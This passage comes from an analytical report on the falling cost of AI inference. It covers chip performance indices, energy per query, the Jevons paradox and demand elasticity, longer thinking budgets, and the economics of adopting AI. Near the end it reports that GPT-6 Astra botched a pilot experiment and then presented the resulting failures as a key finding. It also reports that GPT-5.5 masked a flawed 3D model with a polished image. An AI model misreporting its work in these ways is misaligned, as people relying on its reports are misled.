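A loss of quality can cancel much of the saving from using fewer tokens. If a model uses 40% fewer tokens but its success rate falls from 80% to 60%, its cost per success falls by only 20%. If the success rate falls to 48%, there is no saving.

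### Why newer chips gain more than their peak speed suggests

Chip makers usually advertise peak FLOP per second, which is a poor guide to inference because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an alternative, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian news report on Epoch's figures, the index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, assuming each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process.

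By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 can do the work of about eight H200s, the best chips of the generation before Blackwell. No single specification improved that much. The cloud provider FPT AI Factory says the closely related B300 has just over twice the H200's memory, 1.67 times its memory bandwidth and twice its bandwidth between chips.

These improvements reinforce one another. Suppose a model's weights take up 100 GB on each chip. A chip with 140 GB of memory has 40 GB left for caches. Doubling the memory to 280 GB leaves 180 GB, enough for 4.5 times as many conversations, all of which share each read of the weights. The GB300 can also do fast 4-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia links 72 of them so closely that they can work as one machine.

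The next step, to the VR200 from Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation, is smaller, with about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the agentic inference capacity of the world's AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for peak 8-bit compute. The news report adds that Epoch expects slower growth from now on, partly because the move to Blackwell was unusually large. Epoch calculates the index rather than measuring it directly, and when it checked the index against Kimi K3, the GB300's actual throughput was about half the calculated figure.

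Nvidia claims much larger gains for its new chips. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Vera Rubin systems handle up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as GB300 systems, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. This doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch's figure of 2.2, because Nvidia measured output per megawatt and its "up to" figures describe the most favourable conditions. Every chip can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly. The newer chip will look dozens of times better to a customer who needs a speed that the older one can reach only when serving a handful of users, but a customer who can accept slower answers gains much less.

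Comparisons of Blackwell with the older Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) vary just as much:

- Nvidia reports that a GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as an H200 system.
- IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026), which relies on Nvidia's account, gives up to 35 times lower cost per token than on Hopper.
- SemiAnalysis found up to 65 times the performance of an H100 when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times when the GB300 used 4-bit ones. About a third of the larger figure therefore comes from lower precision.
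- On the recorded coding sessions, Quilici and colleagues found 12 times the performance per dollar for a B300 using 4-bit numbers compared with an H100, running the Qwen3.5 model.

The 12-fold figure is probably the most useful to a buyer because it comes from an independent test of realistic work and includes the price of the chips. Software also accounts for some of the difference. IT-Online reports that new software alone made GB200 systems up to five times as fast at some tasks within four months.

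### Chips that only do inference

GPUs, the general-purpose AI chips that Nvidia sells, are best at serving many users at moderate speed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that OpenAI and other laboratories are evaluating chips from Cerebras, and Groq chips from Nvidia, for uses that need an almost immediate answer, such as live voice conversation. These chips keep data in fast on-chip memory, which is expensive and holds little, so a large model needs many chips.

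The start-up d-Matrix is trying to get round this by stacking ordinary memory directly under the processor. HotHardware's *d-Matrix Claims 20x Bandwidth Density Over NVIDIA Rubin In New Chip* reports the company's claim that its Raptor chip has 20 times the bandwidth per unit of area and uses 13.5 times less power per gigabyte moved. The company also claims 785 tokens a second for each of 32 users on Kimi K3. Each card holds only 32 GB, so d-Matrix would combine dozens. It does not seem to have shown the chip running live.

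Another start-up, Taalas, builds the weights of one model into a chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. But the chip can't run a different model. Its owner has to recover the chip's cost before a better model comes out, which is difficult when the price of a given capability falls several-fold each year. The approach suits a stable, high-volume job more than a service whose customers expect the latest model.

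Cheaper memory doesn't always make tokens cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* describes a calculation by the chip designer OXMIQ Labs for a rack of 72 GPUs running Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Replacing the usual memory with a new kind of flash memory, at the same cost and power, gave the rack 14 times the capacity but only 58% of the bandwidth. Each GPU could then hold a whole copy of the model, instead of eight sharing one. This helped greatly with few users, but with many users the original memory produced cheaper tokens.

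Oviedo and colleagues cite gains of 5- to 20-fold in tokens per watt for specialised inference chips. Independent evidence for such gains is scarce. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists Google's TPU7x and OpenAI's Jalapeño among the chips its public benchmark covers, but none from Cerebras, Taalas or d-Matrix.

### The Joule study's estimate of the savings still available

Oviedo and colleagues also estimated the energy a typical query uses and how much the techniques could save together. They worked from a server's power draw, its throughput and the data centre's overhead. For example, a server with eight H100s that draws 7 kW and generates 2,300 tokens a second uses about 3 joules per token. A 300-token answer then takes 0.25 Wh, or 0.3 Wh with 20% overhead.

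The paper reports this kind of calculation for 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and overhead, using three models with over 200 billion parameters. The median query used 0.31 Wh, close to Google's 0.24 Wh, and half of the results were between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Queries with long reasoning, where the median answer was 5,000 tokens, used 3.91 Wh, about 13 times as much as the median query. If one query in ten needed long reasoning, a service with a billion queries a day would use 1.7 GWh a day instead of 0.7 GWh.

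They put the possible energy savings at 1.5- to 10-fold from better models, 1.5- to 5-fold from better serving and 1.5- to 2.5-fold from better hardware and data centres. Multiplying the top ends would give 125-fold. They reject that calculation because the techniques overlap and involve trade-offs, and combine more moderate figures instead:

*cautious: 1.5 × 2 × 2.5 ≈ 8*

*optimistic: 2 × 2.5 × 4 = 20*

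This 8- to 20-fold saving is measured against H100 servers running models from 2024 and early 2025, so a provider that now runs a recent mixture-of-experts model at 4 bits on GB300s has already made part of it. But the study did not model agents with very long prompts, where smaller caches can save far more than in a short chat.

### Why the gains don't multiply

The example chip illustrates the effect of combining techniques. Each second, it can read 4 terabytes and do 2,000 trillion operations. When it serves 100 users with 4,000 tokens of context each, it reads 50 GB of weights and 130 GB of caches in each pass. If reading and arithmetic happen at the same time, the slower of the two determines how long the pass takes.

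Suppose the provider halves the size of the weights, cuts the caches to a tenth and adds speculative decoding with four guesses per pass. The large model then processes five tokens per user in each pass instead of one, which multiplies its arithmetic per pass by five. For simplicity, this calculation leaves out the small model's work.

| Set-up | Reading time per pass | Arithmetic time per pass | Tokens per user per pass | Time per token | Gain |
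|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 ms | 5 ms | 1 | 45 ms | none |
| 4-bit weights only | 39 ms | 5 ms | 1 | 39 ms | 1.2-fold |
| Smaller caches only | 16 ms | 5 ms | 1 | 16 ms | 2.9-fold |
| Four guesses only | 45 ms | 25 ms | 3.4 | 13 ms | 3.4-fold |
| All three | 9.5 ms | 25 ms | 3.4 | 7.4 ms | 6-fold |

Together, the techniques give a 6-fold gain. Multiplying the gains that each achieves alone would give 11-fold, and multiplying the headline figures (2, 10 and 3.4) would give nearly 70-fold. The actual gain falls short of 11-fold because the chip has so little left to read that the extra arithmetic for the guesses now limits its speed. If the provider guessed one token at a time, the gain would rise to about 8-fold.

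Reducing the time spent on reading could not take this chip past a 9-fold gain, because the arithmetic for one token per user takes 5 ms even if there is nothing to read. To go further, the provider needs faster arithmetic, a model with fewer active parameters or one that solves the task in fewer tokens. Distillation and shorter reasoning therefore remain valuable after a provider has optimised everything else. The savings from different methods can also overlap. If a distilled model is good enough to answer every question, sending it only the easy ones gains nothing.

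Other conflicts arise in real systems. Quilici and colleagues report that speculative decoding did not work in vLLM, a widely used inference program, when providers split a model's layers between groups of chips. Kimi K3 was too big to run on a B200 server without such a split, so it performed very poorly on B200s until programmers fixed the problem. In another case, a scheduling change raised output by 141% but lengthened the typical wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

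Byrnes argues that optimisations of this kind always have a limit. He guesses that they might speed up a careless first version of a system 20-fold, and that perhaps a further 3-fold speedup could still be available many months later. A chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. New models and chips create new inefficiencies for engineers to remove, but removing them doesn't produce a gain that grows exponentially.

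### How much room physics leaves

Physics itself allows far more. In 1961, Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

*E = k T ln 2*

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) counts 12 bits per token, which gives a minimum of 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per token. Its estimate of actual use is about 1.8 joules per token, roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ times the minimum.

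That enormous ratio is a poor guide to what engineers could achieve, because it is based only on the bits in the finished token. A large model does around a trillion operations to produce that token. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, a round number for illustration, the minimum energy per token would be about 3 millionths of a joule, and today's systems would use about 600,000 times as much. Closing the rest of the gap would take a method that chose equally good tokens with almost no computation, and nobody knows whether one exists.

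A more practical limit is the energy needed to move data. With a cache like Llama's, a chip serving a user with 128,000 tokens of context must read 42.9 GB, or 343 billion bits, for each token it generates. d-Matrix claims 0.37 picojoules per bit for its stacked memory, which implies about 5 picojoules for conventional memory. Reading the cache would then take about 1.7 joules per token with conventional memory and 0.13 joules with d-Matrix's. A cache as small as V4.1-Flash's would cut this to 0.005 joules on conventional memory, so better model design saves far more here than better memory does.

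AI already uses less energy than a human brain to produce a short piece of writing, though people often cite the brain, which runs on roughly 20 watts, as evidence that AI could be much more efficient. The median AI query uses 0.31 Wh, as much as a brain uses in just under a minute. A person typing a 225-word answer at 40 words a minute needs more than five minutes, so their brain uses about six times as much energy as the query. A coding task that takes an AI 150 Wh uses as much energy as a brain does in seven and a half hours, so AI is more efficient only if the same task would take a programmer longer than that.

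Computer hardware has also gained on the brain in energy use per operation. Litowitz and colleagues recall that the computing pioneer John von Neumann estimated in the 1950s that a neuron used about 100,000 times less energy per operation than a vacuum tube. His figure for the neuron was 10⁻³ ergs, or 100 picojoules. An H100 server running at full speed uses less than 1 picojoule per 8-bit operation. The two operations are very different, however, because one firing neuron can pass signals to thousands of others.

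The brain's advantage is clearest in learning. Over 20 years, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, whereas Litowitz and colleagues say that one training run for a frontier model may use tens of gigawatt-hours, thousands of times as much. The comparison is not quite fair, because a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, the model may know far more facts than any one person, and a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped.

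### Byrnes's case for a much cheaper kind of AI

Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to eventually replace language models. He thinks it would need very little compute to learn general intelligence from scratch, if programmers implemented it efficiently, and would not depend on training data for its abilities. His claim is about learning, but such a system would probably be cheap to run too, because it has to run to learn.

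He thinks the history of language models gives this idea some indirect support. He estimates that, apart from the transformer, the design that nearly all of them use, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% per year. Much of the other progress came from better data, distillation and optimisations that can only go so far. He takes this as a sign that researchers soon get close to the best that any one approach allows. If someone found a fundamentally better approach, researchers might quickly reach its efficient form, and the cost of AI could drop suddenly.

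But even if language models are close to their limit, a much cheaper approach may not exist. The brain is the best evidence that one might, but estimates of how much computation it does differ by several orders of magnitude, so copying its methods on today's chips could be cheap or very expensive. Nobody has yet demonstrated a system of the kind Byrnes describes.

The history is also less one-sided than Byrnes's account suggests. DeepSeek's main cache per token is 437 times smaller in V4.1-Flash than in the company's first model, and all the models in between were language models built on transformers. Byrnes puts advances in handling long contexts in a separate category and says he doesn't know how to quantify them. Long contexts account for much of the cost of running agents, so his account leaves out one of the largest recent savings in inference.

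Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, calls his reading of their history "a big 'if'", and does not consider the analogy strong evidence in either direction. His scenario is possible, but there is no good basis for estimating when it might happen or how large its effect would be. If he is right, the price trends of the past few years would be little help in predicting it, because they mostly reflect improvements to the existing approach.

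## Whether extra demand absorbs the savings

If inference became ten times as efficient, today's AI work would need only a tenth of the chips and electricity. But people would probably want more work done. In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had soared after James Watt's steam engine cut the coal needed for each task. Cheaper steam power made engines worth installing in many more places. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, reports that an economist gives the same explanation for companies' rising AI bills.

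Economists call the extra use that follows a gain in efficiency the rebound effect. When it is large enough to raise total consumption, as with coal, they call it the Jevons paradox.

### How much demand would have to grow

The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly people respond to price. With an elasticity of 0.7, a 1% fall in price raises use by about 0.7%. Suppose a new technique cuts the compute per task by a factor *k*, providers pass the whole saving on to customers, and *e* is the same at every price. Then:

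*use grows by a factor of k^e*

*total compute changes by a factor of k^e / k = k^(e − 1)*

| Elasticity | Use after a 10-fold price fall | Total compute | Use after a 100-fold price fall | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5-fold | half | 25-fold | a quarter |
| 1 | 10-fold | unchanged | 100-fold | unchanged |
| 1.3 | 20-fold | doubled | 400-fold | 4-fold |

The break-even elasticity, at which extra demand exactly offsets the savings in compute, is 1 only if price and compute per task fall at the same rate. In practice prices fall faster. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that they fall 5- to 10-fold per year, with better algorithms accounting for about 3-fold of that. If the price fell 10-fold and compute per task 3-fold, an elasticity of 0.7 would raise use 5-fold and total compute by about two thirds. The break-even elasticity would be about 0.48 (log 3 / log 10), or 0.68 if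 the price fell 5-fold.

For electricity, the break-even elasticity is somewhat higher, because chips also do more work per unit of energy each year. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), by the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts this improvement at 30% to 40% a year. The break-even elasticity is therefore roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

### What the market for tokens shows

The best available estimates come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many providers. Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices, so the researchers could measure how each host's daily token sales varied with price. They adjusted for speed, delay and the length of context each host allowed.

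A simple comparison across all these models gave an elasticity of 0.55. This figure is misleading because better models tend to cost more and sell more. Comparing hosts of the same model gave 1.08. The preferred estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between hosts, was 1.11. Its standard error is 0.22, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. If these elasticities applied to the whole market, a tenfold efficiency gain would halve total compute at 0.7 and more than triple it at 1.5.

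However, the estimate mostly measures customers switching between hosts, which increases the cheaper host's sales but leaves the total number of tokens sold unchanged. The elasticity of the whole market must therefore be lower than 1.11, which is why Demirer and colleagues consider the Jevons paradox unlikely in the short run. OpenRouter's software also favours cheap hosts when the customer doesn't choose one, which accounts for part of the response to price.

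The data cover only a small part of the market. Closed models cost the same wherever they are sold, so the estimates rely on open-weight models, which supplied about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the inference market, according to Nagle and Yue (2025). The data also leave out people with flat-rate chatbot subscriptions, who pay nothing extra for another question. Cheaper tokens affect these subscribers' use only if the provider raises its usage limits or lowers its fee. That may change if providers start charging by use. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicting that people will buy intelligence "on a meter", like electricity or water.

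The most serious limitation is that demand can take time to respond to lower prices. An insurer that needs a year to build AI into its claims department won't react to one day's discount, but it may start the project because prices have been falling for years. Demirer and colleagues accept that the Jevons paradox could hold over longer periods. The IEA goes further and cites it as one reason why AI's electricity use will keep rising.

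Data from OpenRouter suggests that, in the longer run, customers use the savings to get better models rather than to lower their bills. During 2025, the average price they paid stayed at around $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, while the median score of the models they used, on an index of test results, rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

New models also differed in whether they drew use from older models or added to the total. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. But when Google and xAI released cheap, fast models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1), total use seemed to grow. This is weak evidence that low prices attract new work, because one popular coding app offered Grok Code Fast 1 for free and other events around the launches may have affected the totals.

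### More users and more agents

Customers can spend the savings on more users, more agents or longer reasoning on each task. These three uses have very different limits.

The IEA reports that active users of the major providers tripled in a year while revenue grew fivefold, so revenue per user rose by about two thirds. But chat alone could not fill the data centres that companies are building, because there are only so many people and each can ask only so many questions. The IEA considers ten billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches the world makes. At 1 Wh each, a generous estimate, they would use about 3.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, less than 1% of the 485 TWh that all data centres used in 2025.

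Agents can absorb the savings because they keep working when nobody is waiting for a reply. At 150 Wh per task, Bahi's reference value for a coding agent, 67 million tasks a day would use as much energy as those ten billion queries. The limit is how much work is worth paying for and how much of the output people or other software can check.

### Longer thinking

In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an unusually broad test of how much it helps models to think for longer. They gave models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. When the context got too long, the model replaced earlier steps with a summary and carried on. It could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts on the five main benchmarks, it received feedback on whether each answer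 was right.

The table gives the average gains for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, because the budgets grew by very different amounts.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
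| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, all six were still improving at 10 million tokens, so the small gain there mainly reflects a small increase in budget. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the sample had only twelve problems and the models differed widely.

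Hacking tasks could absorb even more computation. All ten models tested on a set of 71 puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt, and three of the five models tested on a simulated 32-step network attack were still improving at 100 million.

These curves help explain how large the rebound might be. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, describe a common pattern in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. Suppose a solved problem is worth *v* dollars, each tenfold increase in tokens adds *a* to the chance of solving it, and tokens cost *p* dollars each. Someone who buys *T* tokens gets an expected benefit that grows as *v a* log₁₀ *T* and pays *pT*. The best choice is the point where one more token is worth exactly what it costs:

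*T = v a / (p ln 10)*

The number of tokens the user should buy is inversely proportional to the price, so the elasticity is 1. If a solution is worth $100 and *a* is 0.12, about the FrontierMath figure, the user should buy about 1 million tokens at $5 per million, or about 10 million at 50 cents per million. Spending is about $5.20 per problem in both cases, so longer thinking absorbs the whole saving.

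On a task like HealthBench, the same user would buy no extra tokens and keep the money. Demand from new users and from jobs that were previously too expensive to automate would add to the demand from longer thinking, and could push the overall elasticity above 1.

A model can't always make use of a larger token budget, though. When the models weren't told whether their answers were right, at least 92% of attempts on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept repeating itself, not because it ran out of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers added 25 points when the model learned whether each one was right, and 9 points when it didn't. Even the 9 points overstate the practical gain, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right, whereas a real user would have to know which one to trust. Longer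 thinking is therefore most useful where software can check the result, as with code that has good tests.

Another option is to split the budget across ten shorter attempts. At the full budget, this raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions with at least one right answer from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the share rose only from 63% to 65%. Newer models gained less from splitting. They also tended to keep improving for longer on FrontierMath, while the two oldest models levelled off early. Better models can therefore increase demand for long runs even if prices stay the same.

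### Rebound or ordinary growth?

According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold per year, but the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If energy per task had fallen exactly tenfold that year, and all the electricity had gone to the same kinds of task, the number of tasks would have grown 15-fold. If cheaper inference caused all of this growth, and prices fell as fast as energy per task, the elasticity of demand was log 15 / log 10, or about 1.18, which would be a clear case of the Jevons paradox.

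But demand would have grown anyway, as people heard about AI and the models improved. If demand would have grown by a factor *g* at constant prices, the formula becomes

*total compute changes by a factor of g × k^(e − 1)*

If demand would have tripled in 2025 without any fall in price, cheaper inference explains only a 5-fold increase in tasks, and the elasticity was 0.7. On this reading, electricity consumption would have tripled without the efficiency gains, instead of rising by half. The totals fit both readings. They are also rough, since AI data centres also train models and the typical task now takes much more computation.

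A better test would need price cuts unrelated to quality. A provider could offer a lasting discount to randomly chosen customers and follow their total use, across all providers, for a year or more. Demirer and colleagues had no such experiment. Even this experiment would miss part of the effect, because cheap tokens encourage other companies to build new products that customers without the discount can use too.

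Figures on token volumes can't settle whether extra demand absorbs the savings either, because, as the IEA notes, there are no comprehensive statistics on how much people use AI. Demirer and colleagues report that OpenRouter processed over 100 trillion tokens in 2025. They also cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, that companies' spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of that year. If the average price per token was as steady across the industry as on OpenRouter, the number of tokens grew about 2.4-fold in those six months. Rogelberg cites a Silicon Data index in which spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, although the price of a token had fallen by over 90% since 2023.

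The latest electricity projections are weak evidence of a large rebound. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres' electricity use would double to 1,000 TWh by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about 75% of the increase. The IEA's model starts from the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship, so it is largely a forecast of how many chips companies can make and plug in, and says little about how demand responds to price. The IEA's April report also includes a "High Efficiency Case" with lower electricity use, but this assumes the same demand for AI as the main projection. Because it leaves out any rebound, the saving it shows is probably too large.

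### While chips are scarce

Supply currently limits how much AI people can use. In its November report, the IEA lists shortages of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment, and expects them to last for years. In April, the IEA expected the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to continue until at least the end of 2027. In *There's not enough AI*, the investor Tunguz quotes the heads of Alphabet and Amazon saying in 2026 that they could not meet demand. Amazon's Andy Jassy expected the shortfall to continue in 2027.

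If the number of chips is fixed and customers are waiting, a gain in efficiency cannot reduce the compute in use. A tenfold gain simply produces ten times the output. The elasticity then determines how far the price must fall for customers to buy it all, and how much each chip earns:

*price falls by a factor of k^(1/e)*

*revenue per chip changes by a factor of k^(1 − 1/e)*

If the price elasticity of demand is 1.3, a tenfold efficiency gain lowers the price about 6-fold and raises revenue per chip to 1.7 times its previous level. If the elasticity is 0.7, the price has to fall 27-fold, and revenue per chip drops to 37% of its previous level. Either way, a company with twice as many chips as a competitor and equally good software still gets twice the output. Compute remains important as long as demand for it exceeds supply, and cheaper inference may make chips more valuable.

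Chips would instead sit idle if efficiency improved faster than demand could grow. This could happen if most paid work turns out to be like HealthBench, where more thinking adds almost nothing. It could also happen if people have to check or approve each result, because their time would limit how much AI output a firm can use. Chip makers could also overcome the shortages just as demand slows.

A sudden breakthrough could have the same effect for a while. After a 100-fold gain in efficiency, an elasticity of 0.7 would raise use 25-fold, so the work would need only a quarter of the existing chips. If demand were also tripling every year for other reasons, the idle chips would all be in use again after about 15 months. If that growth were only 20% a year, this would take more than seven years, and most of those chips would be obsolete by then.

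## What cheaper inference does to the spread of AI use

Part of the extra demand that follows a fall in price comes from jobs nobody gave to AI before because it cost too much. But inference is only one of the costs. A firm, a school or a household has reason to use AI for a job when

*value of the result > inference + integration + checking + errors*

Integration is the cost of connecting the model to the user's files, software and habits, spread over all the jobs it will do. The cost of checking is mostly the time of the people who read the output. The last cost is the chance that a mistake gets through, multiplied by the damage it would do, including any legal liability. Cheaper inference directly lowers only the first of the four costs.

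### A tenfold price cut in two cases

Suppose a local history society wants a model to read a million scanned pages and summarize each one. At 1,000 tokens per page and 100 per summary, the model reads a billion tokens and writes 100 million. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the job would cost $12,000.

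An investment firm wants the same model to draft a valuation memo. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that the model cost an average of $26.54 per task across nine benchmarks, and this example uses that figure as the price of the memo. The other figures, two hours of checking at $150 an hour and a 2% chance of a mistake that costs the firm $10,000, are invented for illustration.

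| | Archive now | Archive, inference 10 times cheaper | Memo now | Memo, inference 10 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | $12,000 | $1,200 | $27 | $3 |
| Integration | $500 | $500 | $30 | $30 |
| Checking | $500 | $500 | $300 | $300 |
| Errors | $100 | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| Total | $13,100 | $2,300 | $557 | $533 |
| Value of the result | $5,000 | $5,000 | $500 | $500 |

The price cut makes the archive worth reading. It takes only 4% off the cost of the memo, which still costs more than it is worth. In general, if inference makes up a share *i* of the total and becomes *k* times cheaper, the total falls by

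*i × (1 − 1/k)*

so even free inference could save the investment firm no more than 5%. Cutting half an hour from the checking would save $75, three times as much as the price cut, and would make the memo worthwhile.

But cheaper inference can help the firm indirectly. For $27, it could then run the model ten times instead of once and use the extra runs to recalculate figures and check them against the source files. If that saved the human reviewer half an hour, the memo would pass the test. How well this works depends on the job. McFadyen and colleagues found that extra computation helps much more when the model can get feedback on whether its answer is right.

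### Uses that price holds back

Price matters most for jobs like the archive and continuous monitoring, where there is a lot to read and each item is worth little. A model that reads 1,000 tokens of sensor data a minute from one machine reads 526 million tokens a year. That costs about $4,200 with Fable 5.2, or about $100 with the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B at its September price. At $4,200 per machine, a factory might monitor only its most important one, but at a tenth of that price it could monitor ten for the same total.

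For private tutoring, the price of inference mostly affects which model a family can afford. A lesson might consist of 30 answers of 300 tokens each, with the model reading 5,000 tokens of conversation and course material before each answer. Without discounts for cached text, 250 such lessons a year would cost $390 with Fable 5.2 and $11 with Qwen. A family living on $3 a day would spend over a third of its income on Fable 5.2, or 1% on Qwen. A tenfold price cut would bring the cost of Fable 5.2, the better tutor, down to $39. Translation costs less because the model needs to read the text only once. Translating a book of 100,000 words costs about $6.40 with Fable 5.2 and 23 cents with Qwen.

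Manufacturers who want to put models inside devices are paid once, at the sale, but would have to pay for inference for as long as the device is used. If a $40 toy talked to a child as much as the tutor does, five years of conversations with Qwen in the cloud would cost $54. A tenfold cut would reduce that to about $5, which the manufacturer could include in the toy's price.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its price for many tasks. Eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and reported that it scored 5.5 points higher than Fable on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). OpenAI ran Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, which probably widens the difference in cost. Still, some buyers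 could cut their costs substantially just by changing models.

Some uses also need speed. O'Shei reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task on the benchmarks and more than four minutes to produce its first token. A model that slow could still be used to process an archive, but it would be useless to a pupil waiting for an answer, however low the price.

### Uses that reliability holds back

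*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI agents can complete real freelance jobs. It uses 240 projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

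In October 2025 the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of freelance projects. By mid-2026 Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

These rates show how price and reliability interact. Suppose a client tries the AI first and hires a freelancer if it fails. This saves money when

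*success rate × freelancer's fee > inference + checking*

The next table assumes a $200 fee, $30 of the client's time to check the work, and $26.54 for inference, which is Fable 5.2's inference cost on other tasks.

| Success rate | Expected saving on fees | Net result per project | Net result, inference 10 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (October 2025) | $5 | $52 loss | $28 loss |
| 16.1% (mid-2026) | $32 | $24 loss | about even |
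| 41.3% (November 2026) | $83 | $26 gain | $50 gain |

For this kind of work, cheaper inference had little value until the models improved. At the 2025 success rate, the client would have lost $25 per project even if inference had been free. At the current rate, a tenfold price cut nearly doubles the gain.

The calculation assumes that the client can tell good work from bad. Mazeika and colleagues' evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but they were trained and could compare the work with the professional's version. AI judges did much worse. The Decoder reports that one gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the success rate that humans did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed, and evaluators could see the flaws only by opening the model. So for now a person still has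 to check the work, and the cost of checking doesn't fall with the price of tokens.

Mazeika and colleagues measure savings with their own metric, "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of the projects would fall if the client used the cheapest successful method for each. It leaves out the cost of checking the work and of failed attempts, so it is the most a client could save.

Unlike much office work, a freelancer's project also comes with a clear brief. Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on the index would not mean that AI could take over whole professions, because the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. The index also excludes work that requires talking to people.

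Epoch AI's test of models on its own work is closer to an ordinary job. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human had submitted it.

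The mistakes took expertise to find. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who relied only on the write-up could have published that finding.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with the newest models, and again none of the six met the standard for employees. The October test had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because the models had become reliable enough at it for a quick look to be sufficient. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart at the first try, so Epoch has partly automated that step.

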